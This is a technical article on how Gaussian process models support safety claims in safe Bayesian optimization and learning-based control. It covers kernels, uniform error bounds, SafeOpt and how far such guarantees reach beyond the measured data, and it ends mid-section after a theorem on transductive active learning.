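# Safety guarantees from Gaussian process models outside the region of their training data

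## How a Gaussian process turns data into a safety claim

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Engineers and statisticians use it to estimate a function they can measure only at some inputs. They first describe what kind of function they expect, then condition that description on the measurements to get a prediction and a standard deviation for every other input. Geostatisticians call this method kriging.

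The standard deviation makes GPs attractive where errors cause damage. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) names robotics and biomedical engineering as fields that search for a system's best setting by trial while trying to avoid dangerous ones. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) reviews another use, in which a controller repeatedly predicts a machine's path over the next few moments and picks inputs that keep the machine within its limits. The GP learns what the physical model of the machine leaves out.

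A typical safety claim based on a GP is that, with probability at least 99%, no setting the procedure tries will take the machine below its safety limit. Near measured inputs, data support this claim. Farther away, the same formulas still give predictions and standard deviations, but their reliability depends increasingly on the user's initial assumptions.

### Prior, kernel and posterior

The user first picks a mean function $m(x)$ and a kernel $k(x,x')$. Together they fix the prior, which is the distribution over functions before any data. Under the prior, the function's values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with means $m(x_i)$ and covariances $k(x_i,x_j)$. Most users set $m$ to zero. Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024), in *Inference at the data's edge*, call this a mild assumption because it concerns only what to expect in the absence of data. That is fair where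 there are data, but where there are none, the predicted mean is just the assumed zero.

The kernel matters more. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

in which the lengthscale $\ell$ sets how far a measurement carries. The correlation between two function values is 1 at zero distance, 0.61 at one lengthscale and 0.01 at three. Functions drawn from this prior are infinitely differentiable. The Matérn kernels allow rougher ones: with smoothness 1/2 the kernel is $\exp(-r/\ell)$ at distance $r$ and its functions are continuous but jagged, while with smoothness 3/2 it is $(1+\sqrt{3}\,r/\ell)\exp(-\sqrt{3}\,r/\ell)$ and its functions have one derivative. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, argue that nobody should use the squared exponential kernel by default, though several popular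 software packages do.

Now the data come in. Suppose each measurement is $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, with independent normal noise of variance $\tau^2$. Conditioning the prior on $n$ such measurements gives another GP, the posterior, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}),$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x).$$

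Here $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, $\mathbf{y}$ lists the measured values, $\mathbf{m}$ lists the prior means at the training inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The posterior mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the measured values and their prior means. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the part that the measurements account for.

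The measured values $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the first formula and nowhere in the second. For fixed kernel settings, the stated uncertainty depends on where the measurements lie and not at all on what they were. An engineer whose readings turn out ten times wilder than the prior led her to expect gets exactly the same error band as one whose readings are tame. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, trace this to the assumption that the model is correct, and remark that in practice it usually is not. Their remedy is the common one of choosing the kernel settings from the data. The usual procedure picks the lengthscale, prior variance and noise variance that minimise (for a zero prior mean)

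$$\mathbf{y}^\top (K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} + \log\det(K+\tau^2 I),$$

so that the measured values do affect the band, by way of a handful of fitted numbers. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this objective can have several local minima and that the result may depend on where the search starts.

Far from the data, the formulas simplify. With the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, every entry of $\mathbf{k}(x)$ shrinks towards zero as $x$ moves away from a finite set of training inputs, so $\mu(x)$ returns to $m(x)$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ to $k(x,x)$. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) relies on this return to keep a tree-based model from extrapolating with false confidence. (Kernels that do not decay with distance, such as linear or periodic ones, behave differently.)

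Many other methods lack this property. Cho and colleagues fitted a quadratic regression, a GP and a related kernel method to simulated data between −3 and 1, then extended all three past 1. The kernel method treats its fitted curve as known when computing uncertainty, and its uncertainty band shrank as the curve drifted back to the average. Only the GP's band contained the true function throughout. The test used one simulated function, but the mechanism behind the result is general. With a squared exponential kernel, however, many measurements packed into a small area drive the GP's variance close to zero well outside that area.

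### One measurement, worked through

Take a single input, a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and variance 1, a prior mean of zero, and one noise-free observation, $f(0)=1$. At distance $r$ from it the formulas reduce to

$$\mu = e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - e^{-r^2}.$$

Here, an input is safe if $f \ge 0$, and the engineer calls it safe if the prediction minus two standard deviations is at least zero.

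| Distance $r$ | Mean $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Lower edge $\mu-2\sigma$ | Probability of $f\ge 0$ under the model | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 99.9% | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −0.06 | 97.0% | no |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.98 | 77.7% | no |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 | 50.4% | no |

The lower edge crosses zero where $e^{-r^2} = 4/5$, which gives a certified radius of $\sqrt{\ln 1.25} \approx 0.47$. At $r=3$ the measurement has almost no influence, and the model's probability that the input is safe is close to 1/2.

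The radius of 0.47 depends on the choice of lengthscale and kernel as well as on the data. With a general lengthscale the radius is $0.47\,\ell$, and one observation gives no information about $\ell$ because the lengthscale drops out of the fitting objective above. With the same lengthscale, observation and two standard deviations, the radius is 0.32 for the Matérn kernel of smoothness 3/2 and 0.11 for smoothness 1/2. Far from the data, a GP safety claim is based on the prior. If the engineer had defined safety as $f \ge -2.5$, every input on the line would have passed even before she measured anything, because the prior's own band runs from −2 to 2.

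The certificate can also be false near the data. The function $\cos 5x$ equals 1 at zero and is smooth, but it turns negative at $x \approx 0.31$, well inside the certified radius. The arithmetic is correct, but the certificate relies on the prior being right, and a prior with lengthscale 1 makes a function that changes this fast improbable, not impossible.

More data push the boundary outwards. If the engineer measures at $x=0.4$, which is inside the certified region, and gets the predicted value of 0.92, the certified radius on that side grows from 0.47 to about 0.96. The new boundary is further from the nearest measurement than the old one was, because two measurements also help constrain the slope.

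### From a band to a safe set

Practical methods follow the same steps with more care. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the controller of a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, by flying it with one setting after another. Their safety function assigns each setting a number, such as the smallest distance between a robot and an obstacle along the whole trajectory, and the setting is safe if that number is not negative. Nobody knows the function in advance, and each trial gives a noisy measurement of its value for the setting tested.

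The engineer starts from a few settings known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator. After each trial she updates the GP and computes a lower bound on the safety function, $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$, where the scaling factor $\beta$ says how many standard deviations to subtract. The inputs at which this bound reaches the safety threshold $h$ form the certified safe set:

$$S = \{x : \mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge h\}.$$

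The procedure may then try only inputs in $S$, and this rule turns the set into a guarantee. It picks an input that may either perform well or enlarge the safe set, measures there, and repeats.

A controller can apply the same rule at every moment of operation. In a benchmark in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the controller may choose an action only if the physical model's prediction, plus the GP's correction, minus an error bound, stays above a limit. The error bound is allowed to fail with probability at most 0.001.

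The safety proof is then nearly immediate. If the true function lies inside the band at every input and after every update, every certified input is safe, and a procedure that visits only certified inputs never fails. The difficulty is in ensuring that this condition holds. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of this family of algorithms replaced the theoretically justified $\beta$ with a heuristic, usually the constant 2. They judge that this substitution, which the worked example also made, removes the theoretical guarantee altogether.

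### What the probability refers to

A figure such as 95% can stand for quite different promises, and papers on GPs use at least three of them.

A Bayesian credible interval applies to one input at a time. If the function is a draw from the prior and the noise model is right, the interval $\mu(x) \pm 1.96\,\sigma(x)$ contains $f(x)$ with probability 95%. A robot that passes through many states needs the intervals to hold at all of them together, which can be much less likely. For ten inputs so far apart that their function values are practically independent, all ten intervals hold with probability $0.95^{10}$, about 60%. For a hundred such inputs, the probability is below 1%.

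A uniform error bound covers every input at once. In the form that Fiedler and colleagues give, which also covers every round $t$ of measurement,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The safety proof needs this statement. In its usual version, the source of the randomness also changes. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) contrasts Bayesian intervals, which treat the function as a draw from the prior, with frequentist bounds, which hold over repeated sampling of the data. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain the frequentist reading as one in which an adversary may choose any function below a stated limit of complexity, and the probability comes only from the measurement noise.

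The two kinds of statement can disagree sharply. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) cites a result by Hadji and Szabó on squared exponential kernels with a lengthscale fitted to the data. For a large class of true functions, the probability that the Bayesian credible set (a ball around the whole estimated function) contains the true function falls to zero as data accumulate.

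In conformal prediction, the user holds back $m$ measurements, divides the size of the GP's error on each by the GP's stated standard deviation there, and chooses a multiplier $\hat q$ high enough to cover the desired share $1-\alpha$ of these ratios. The interval $\mu(x)\pm\hat q\,\sigma(x)$ then contains a new measurement $Y$ with a probability between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(1+m)$, averaged over where the new point falls. This holds even if the kernel is wrong, provided the new point comes from the same source as the held-back ones. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) notes that the method cannot guarantee coverage at a given input without further assumptions.

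A band can have high average coverage and still fail outside the training data, which is a serious gap for safety there. Suppose 90% of test points lie among the measurements and the rest lie outside. A band that contains the true value at every point among the measurements and at none of the points outside still has 90% coverage.

### Two ways to limit a function

No finite set of measurements can rule out a sharp drop in the function between or beyond the measured points. A uniform bound therefore has to exclude some functions in advance, and most papers do this in one of two ways.

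The first works through the kernel. Place a copy of the kernel at each of several inputs, scale each copy up or down, and add them:

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, k(x,x_i).$$

All such sums, together with their limits, make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, which is in plain words the set of functions that the kernel can build at finite cost. The cost is the RKHS norm,

$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i,x_j)}\,.$$

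Kanagawa and colleagues explain that the norm grows as a function becomes larger in magnitude or rougher. The kernel determines what counts as rough, so the same function can have a small norm under one kernel and no finite norm under another.

In the worked example, the posterior mean has norm 1, the lowest of any function that passes through the measurement $f(0)=1$. Any function that also drops to −0.42 at $x=0.4$, as $\cos 5x$ does, has a norm of at least 3.6. Formal error bounds typically require an upper limit $B$ on the norm. With noise-free data, the prediction error at $x$ never exceeds $\|f\|_k\,\sigma(x)$. If the engineer had known that the norm of $f$ was at most 2, her band of two standard deviations would have been certain to contain $f$ at every input.

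The other limit makes no reference to a kernel. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

that is, if it never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. From $f(0)=1$ and a known $L$ it follows at once that $f$ stays non-negative out to distance $1/L$. For $\cos 5x$ the constant is 5, so the safe radius is 0.2, which is correct and somewhat cautious, given that the function first reaches zero at 0.31. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant in this manner to extend their safe set from one certified setting to its neighbours.

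A limit on a function's norm also limits how fast the function can change. With the squared exponential kernel, a function of norm $B$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $B/\ell$. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) uses this kind of relation to drop the separate Lipschitz assumption. A limit on the Lipschitz constant does not imply a limit on the norm, because a function with a sharp corner can have a small Lipschitz constant and still lie outside the squared exponential kernel's RKHS.

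### Where the data region ends

The data region is the part of the input space that the training inputs cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. With a finite sample, the region has no clean border, because each measurement occupies a single point and almost every input of interest lies at some distance from all of them. Statisticians call the region the support of the input distribution, a term that misleadingly suggests a clean border.

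Whether that distance is large depends on how fast the function varies. Half a unit is close for a lengthscale of 1 and remote for a lengthscale of 0.1. Nor is it enough to lie between measurements, since an input midway between two distant clusters may be as poorly covered as one beyond them both. Kanagawa and colleagues use a graded measure, the fill distance, which is the size of the largest hole in the data near an input $x$:

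$$h_\rho(x) = \sup_{\|\tilde x - x\|\le\rho}\ \min_i \|\tilde x - x_i\| .$$

The quantity $h_\rho(x)$ is the largest distance from any point within $\rho$ of $x$ to its nearest measurement. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness $\alpha$ and noise-free data, the posterior variance at $x$ is at most a constant times $h_\rho(x)^{2\alpha}$ once $h_\rho(x)$ is small enough. The uncertainty is therefore small where measurements are dense, and it shrinks at a known rate as the gaps between them shrink. This is the mathematical basis for the good reputation of GPs inside the data region.

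Dense coverage, however, takes many more data points as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with spacing 0.1 has 11 points on a unit interval and about 1.8 million in a six-dimensional unit cube. A drone or a robot arm with a handful of state variables will therefore spend much of its time in states that are, by any strict standard, outside its training data.

Sometimes the border is sharp after all. Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, estimates the effect of events such as a court ruling by fitting a GP to the record before the event and extending it past that date, to see what would otherwise have happened. Every later date lies outside the data region by construction. The record identifies the function up to the event, and beyond it the smoothness encoded in the kernel takes over. Cho measures what is left open by asking how far two functions can disagree at a new input $x$ if both have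 norm at most $B$ and they agree at every measured input:

$$\omega_B(x) = \sup\{|f(x)-f'(x)| : \|f\|_k,\|f'\|_k \le B,\ f(x_i)=f'(x_i)\ \text{for all } i\}.$$

For noise-free data this works out to $2B\,\sigma(x)$. In the one-measurement example with $B=2$, two functions that match at zero can differ by almost 4 at distance 3. Without the limit $B$, they can differ by any amount, since one can add any multiple of a function that is zero at every measured input.

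A finite error band outside the data thus always depends on something that the data did not supply. Researchers differ on what an engineer may guarantee there. Some hold that one uniform bound can cover the whole domain, provided that its assumptions hold. Others would base safety only on limits that an engineer can state and defend, such as a maximum rate of change. A more cautious position is to guarantee nothing outside the data and to keep the system near the data, or at least able to return to it. Still others would build physical knowledge into the prior, so that the predictions the model reverts to far from any measurement are trustworthy.

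## The view that one bound covers the whole domain

On one view, extrapolation poses no separate safety problem, because a uniform error bound is proved for every input in the domain, including those far outside the measurements. Where data are missing, $\sigma(x)$ is large, so the error band is wide and the input fails the safety test. A machine that visits only certified inputs should then be as safe far from its data as near them. Most of the theory of safe learning with GPs follows this reasoning, which is mathematically correct.

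### The proof without noise

Suppose the measurements are exact and the prior mean is zero. The RKHS has an inner product $\langle f,g\rangle_k$, which works like the dot product of two vectors, and $\|f\|_k^2=\langle f,f\rangle_k$. The space is called "reproducing" because the inner product of a function with the kernel centred at $x$ gives the function's value at $x$, so $f(x)=\langle f,k(\cdot,x)\rangle_k$.

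The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measured values, $\mu(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)f(x_i)$, with weights $\mathbf{w}(x)=K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$. Writing every function value as an inner product and subtracting gives

$$f(x)-\mu(x)=\Big\langle f,\; k(\cdot,x)-\sum_i w_i(x)\,k(\cdot,x_i)\Big\rangle_k .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms. The squared norm of the right-hand function multiplies out to

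$$k(x,x)-2\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{k}(x)+\mathbf{w}^\top K\,\mathbf{w}=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)=\sigma^2(x),$$

and therefore

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le \|f\|_k\,\sigma(x)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021) point out in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that mathematicians who interpolate scattered data call $\sigma(x)$ the power function. The inequality involves no probability and holds for every $x$. It cannot be improved without further knowledge. For any $x$ away from the data, some function of norm $B$ is zero at every measured input and equals $B\sigma(x)$ at $x$, so a narrower band would exclude it.

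### What noise adds

With noisy measurements, the error has two sources, which *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) treats separately. Even noise-free readings would leave some error, because the measurements do not determine the function. The argument above limits this part to $\|f\|_k\,\sigma(x)$. The noise contributes at most $\sigma(x)$ times a single random number, which measures the size of all the noise so far and does not depend on $x$. If that number stays below its limit, the band holds at every input simultaneously, so the engineer needs no extra correction to check more inputs, or remote ones. I know of no better argument for the view.

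The three best-known bounds differ in how they limit the random number. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, gave the first of this form. With $B$ as the limit on the norm, their scaling factor is

$$\beta_t=\sqrt{2B^2+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)} .$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, and $t$ counts the rounds, because the band has to survive every update. The remaining quantity, $\gamma_t$, is the maximum information gain: the most that $t$ measurements anywhere in the domain could reveal about the function,

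$$\gamma_t=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_t}\tfrac12\ln\det\!\big(I+K/\tau^2\big).$$

The maximum information gain is large when the kernel allows many independent ups and downs, because noise can then be mistaken for a real feature of the function in more ways. After $t$ measurements in $d$ dimensions, it grows at most like $(\ln t)^{d+1}$ for the squared exponential kernel, and at most like $t^{d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}\ln t$ for a Matérn kernel of smoothness $\nu>1$. With six inputs and smoothness 5/2, the exponent of $t$ in the Matérn limit is 0.89, so the limit rises almost in proportion to the number of measurements. The exact maximum is computationally intractable, but a greedy choice of inputs reaches at least 63% of it, which is enough to give a usable upper limit. The theorem also requires that the noise average zero given everything that came before and never exceed a known size.

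Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced the large constant and the cubed logarithm:

$$\beta_t=B+R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)} .$$

The constant $R$ describes the noise, which must be $R$-sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. Normal noise meets this condition, and so does any zero-mean noise that stays between $-R$ and $R$. The term $\ln(1/\delta)$ grows slowly as the allowed chance of failure $\delta$ shrinks, so making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller adds only 9.2 under the root. The theorem requires the GP to use a noise variance slightly above 1, whatever the real noise is.

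The third bound follows from a doctoral thesis, Abbasi-Yadkori (2012), *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* spells it out and remarks that machine-learning researchers have seldom used it:

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\tau}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K_t/\tau^2\big)+2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the noise variance the user enters into the GP, and $K_t$ is the kernel matrix of the inputs measured so far. The log-determinant is twice the information gain of those inputs, so the engineer can compute it without maximizing over all possible experiments.

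All three theorems treat $f$ as fixed and allow the engineer to choose each input based on earlier readings. None requires the GP prior to be true. Chowdhury and Gopalan call their prior and noise model "only an aid to algorithm design". The theorems do require $f$ to belong to the RKHS of the chosen kernel and to have norm at most $B$, and many researchers doubt that an engineer can know $B$.

The differences are easiest to see in the running example, which uses a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and variance 1. Let $B=2$ and $\delta=1\%$, let the noise never exceed 0.1, and suppose every reading at $x=0$ is exactly 1. An input is safe if $f\ge 0$.

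| Bound | Noise variance in the GP | $\beta$ after one reading | Readings at 0 until the lower edge there is above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | 0.01 | over 300 | over 100,000 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | about 1 | 2.3 | 7 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | 0.01 | 5.7 | 1 |

The smallest $\beta$ does not give the narrowest band at the measured input, because the band's width also depends on the GP's standard deviation. After one reading, the standard deviation at zero is 0.71 if the formulas use a noise variance of 1, and 0.10 if they use 0.01.

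### A valid band that certifies almost nothing

Far from all measurements, $\mu(x)$ returns to zero and $\sigma(x)$ to the prior standard deviation, so the band becomes

$$\pm\,\beta\sqrt{k(x,x)} .$$

Far from the data, the third bound gives an interval of ±5.7 in the example. This is valid but weaker than what the norm assumption already implies. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to $f(x)=\langle f,k(\cdot,x)\rangle_k$ gives $|f(x)|\le B\sqrt{k(x,x)}$, so a norm limit of 2 confines the function to the range from −2 to 2 before any measurements. A remote input therefore passes the test only if the safety threshold is so low that the assumption alone would have shown the input to be safe.

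Collecting more data in one place does not narrow the band far away. After 100 readings at zero, $\beta$ has risen from 5.7 to 6.3 while the standard deviation far away is still 1, so the band there is wider. An engineer can avoid this widening by intersecting each new band with the earlier ones. The certified radius around zero grows only from 0.14 to 0.16. With the customary factor of 2, it would have been 0.46 after a single reading, which shows why practitioners are tempted to use that factor.

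*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports an experiment that used a factor of 2 where a valid one would have exceeded 10. The experimenters generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with norm 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, all taken between 0 and 1, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each set. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 bands failed to contain the function somewhere on the interval. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the band must have failed most of the time for some functions and hardly ever for others. Such failures are to be expected outside the measured stretch. The lengthscale was about 0.14, so the band was close to ±2 over most of the interval, while a norm of 10 allows values up to 10.

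Defenders of a single bound can fairly reply that this experiment is evidence against the shortcut but not against the theorem. Without the shortcut, however, the band is five times wider and nearly useless for certifying anything outside the training data.

### Treating the function as a draw from the prior

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, do not assume a limit on the RKHS norm. They object that the constants in RKHS bounds are very hard to calculate and that the bounds cover fewer functions when the kernel is smoother. They instead assume that the unknown function is a random draw from the GP prior and that the noise is normal with a known variance. Neither assumption implies the other. As Srinivas and colleagues note, a draw from a GP has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, so the RKHS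 theorems exclude the functions that the prior produces.

The proof starts with a grid fine enough that every input lies within a distance $s$ of a grid point. At any one grid point the posterior is normal, and the probability that $f$ lies more than $\beta$ standard deviations from the mean is at most $e^{-\beta^2/2}$. With $M$ grid points, the probability of a failure at any of them is at most $M e^{-\beta^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

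$$\beta=\sqrt{2\ln(M/\delta)} .$$

Continuity takes care of the inputs between grid points. Over a distance $s$ the true function changes by at most $L_f s$, the posterior mean by at most $L_\mu s$, and the posterior standard deviation by at most some amount $\omega(s)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le \beta\,\sigma(x)+(L_f+L_\mu)\,s+\beta\,\omega(s)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ in the domain.}$$

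A cube with edge length $r$ in $d$ dimensions needs at most $(1+r/s)^d$ grid points. With $s=0.001$ and $\delta=1\%$, $\beta$ is 4.8 for a unit interval and 9.6 for a six-dimensional unit cube. The grid exists only in the proof, so the engineer can make it as fine as she likes, and she may need a finer one than this. With a squared exponential kernel of lengthscale 1, 100 measurements and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the general formula for $\omega(0.001)$ gives about 3.5, which would dominate the bound. At a spacing of one billionth it gives 0.0035, while $\beta$ for the unit interval rises only to 7.1 because it depends on $M$ through a logarithm.

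The constant $L_f$ may come from a simple physical model of the machine. If no such model is available, Lederer and colleagues derive the constant from the prior. The derivative of a GP draw is a draw from another GP, and they bound its largest value with a bound that holds with a chosen probability. This step needs a kernel with continuous partial derivatives up to the fourth order, which rules out Matérn kernels of smoothness 1/2 and 3/2.

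An engineer can compute every quantity in this bound, which is an advantage over having to guess a norm limit. But the guarantee is Bayesian, so it gives no assurance about a single machine whose behaviour is untypical of the prior, as $\cos 5x$ is under a lengthscale of 1. Lederer and colleagues stress that for the squared exponential kernel the prior's support contains every continuous function. Functions close to $\cos 5x$ therefore have positive probability, but the band need not contain any of them. Far from the data, the bound is again a fixed multiple of the prior standard deviation, here ±4.8 or more.

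### Working outwards from a safe seed

A band that certifies little far from the data can still be useful to a procedure that moves in short steps. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced the best-known such procedure, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their applications was choosing stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted in patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting causes pain. The user supplies a finite list of settings, a kernel, a safety threshold $h$, a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a seed set of settings known to be safe. SafeOpt then repeats the following steps.

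1. Compute the band at every setting and intersect it with the bands from earlier rounds, so that it can only shrink. Call its lower and upper edges $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$.
2. Starting from each setting $x$ that is already certified, certify every $x'$ for which $\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between the two.
3. List the expanders. These are certified settings where a good reading might certify something new, because $u_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$ for at least one uncertified $x'$.
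4. List the possible maximisers, which are the certified settings whose upper edge is at least as high as the best lower edge in the certified set.
5. Measure at whichever expander or possible maximiser has the widest band, and update the GP.

In the running example, a norm of 2 implies a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. After one reading at zero, the third bound puts the lower end of the confidence interval there at 0.42, so SafeOpt certifies inputs up to 0.21 away. It can then measure near the edge of the certified region and extend it further. The steps are long where the function stays high and shrink toward zero near the threshold. SafeOpt never jumps across an unsafe region, because every input within one step of a certified input is safe.

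Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt's result with the best setting in a reachable set, rather than the best overall. This set contains every setting that step 2 could eventually certify from the seed if one knew the function to within an error $\epsilon$ on the safe settings. Their theorem assumes a limit on the function's norm, a valid Lipschitz constant, bounded noise and a truly safe seed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt then never measures at an unsafe setting, and after finitely many rounds it identifies a setting whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best in the reachable set. The number of rounds in the guarantee grows with the size of the reachable set and with $1/\epsilon^2$.

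In its original form, SafeOpt relies on the Lipschitz constant to certify settings beyond the current certified set, so the GP band only has to be right at settings already certified. Sui and colleagues mention that SafeOpt could also certify any setting where the lower edge of the GP band reaches $h$. A variant popular in robotics uses this test alone, so it relies on the GP to extrapolate beyond the certified set.

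The theory in the 2015 paper uses the factor of Srinivas and colleagues. With it, SafeOpt would need more than 100,000 readings at the seed before it could take its first step in the example above. The implementations listed in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* set $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4 instead. The paper also describes 10,000 heuristic SafeOpt runs on one random function, each from a random safe start and with a slightly cautious Lipschitz constant. The algorithm measured at an unsafe input in 2,862 of them.

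### Extending the method to moving systems

SafeOpt tests one setting at a time and assumes that a trial does not affect later ones. But a robot's action determines where the robot will be next. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, adapt the method to this case. They split the dynamics into a known physical model and an unknown error, which a GP learns from observed transitions. They call a system safe while it stays in the region of attraction, the set of states from which the current control policy brings it back to its target.

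The algorithm uses a Lyapunov function $v$, a non-negative function of the state that is zero only at the target. The energy of a mechanical system is a typical candidate. If every state with $v(x)\le c$ leads to a next state with a smaller $v$, a system that starts in this set never leaves it and eventually reaches the target. Because the next state is uncertain, the algorithm uses the GP band to compute the largest value $v$ could take after one step, and requires this to be lower than the current value. It checks the condition on a grid of states, with a margin from Lipschitz constants to cover the states between grid points.

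The algorithm then looks for the policy that gives the largest certified region. It collects data where the band is widest, but takes only actions that would keep the system inside the region even in the worst case within the band. As the band narrows, the certified region grows. The engineer needs to start with a policy that already works in some small neighbourhood of the target.

If the unknown error has a bounded norm and $\beta$ is of the same type as Chowdhury and Gopalan's, three results hold jointly with probability at least $1-\delta$. The certified region lies inside the true region. Data collection never drives the system out of the true region. The algorithm eventually explores at least as much as could an observer who started from the same safe set and knew the next value of $v$ there to within $\epsilon$.

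Berkenkamp and colleagues tried a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. Their physical model understated the mass and left out friction. After 50 data points the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region, and the pendulum never fell. They fixed $\beta$ at 2 because they found the theoretical band too conservative for efficient learning. As they acknowledge, the band then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states together. The run therefore shows that the method can work, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

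### The uncertainty that no safe measurement removes

If an engineer may measure only in a safe set, even unlimited data can leave her uncertain about what lies outside. Lederer and colleagues give a simple limit in their 2021 paper. For a kernel that depends only on distance and decreases with it, if $n$ measurements lie within distance $\rho$ of $x$, then

$$\sigma^2(x)\le k(0)-\frac{k(\rho)^2}{k(0)+\tau^2/n} .$$

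With the squared exponential kernel of the running example and $\rho=1$, the right-hand side never falls below 0.63, however large $n$ is. If all the measurements are taken at one input at distance 1, the formula is exact, so the variance never falls below 0.63 either.

Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, turn this remainder into a general quantity. Let $S$ be the set of inputs at which the engineer may measure. The irreducible uncertainty at $x$ is the standard deviation that would be left if she knew the function perfectly on $S$:

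$$\eta_S^2(x)=\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\mid f(x')\text{ for all }x'\in S\big] .$$

It is zero inside $S$ and usually positive outside, where its size depends strongly on the kernel. Suppose that $S$ is a long interval, $x$ lies beyond its end, and the prior standard deviation is 1.

| Distance beyond $S$, in lengthscales | $\eta_S$, Matérn 1/2 | $\eta_S$, Matérn 3/2 | $\eta_S$, squared exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
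| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |

With smoothness 1/2, only the value at the end of the interval helps predict the function beyond it. With smoothness 3/2, the slope there also helps. Draws from the squared exponential prior are so smooth that their values on any interval, however short, determine them everywhere, so in principle the engineer could learn the whole function without leaving $S$. Whether the uncertainty outside $S$ is irreducible therefore depends on the model, and a real machine may be less predictable than the squared exponential kernel implies.

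Hübotter and colleagues ask how fast the engineer can get down to this floor. She has a set $A$ of targets, which may lie outside $S$, and always takes the measurement in $S$ that is expected to reduce her uncertainty about $A$ the most. One version of the rule measures uncertainty by the joint entropy of the targets (they call it ITL), another by the sum of the targets' variances (VTL). Their Theorem 3.2 states that for some constant $C$, after $n$ measurements,

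$$\sigma_n^2(x)\le \eta_S^2(x)+C\,\frac{\gamma_{A,S}(n)}{\sqrt n}\quad\text{for every } x\in A .$$

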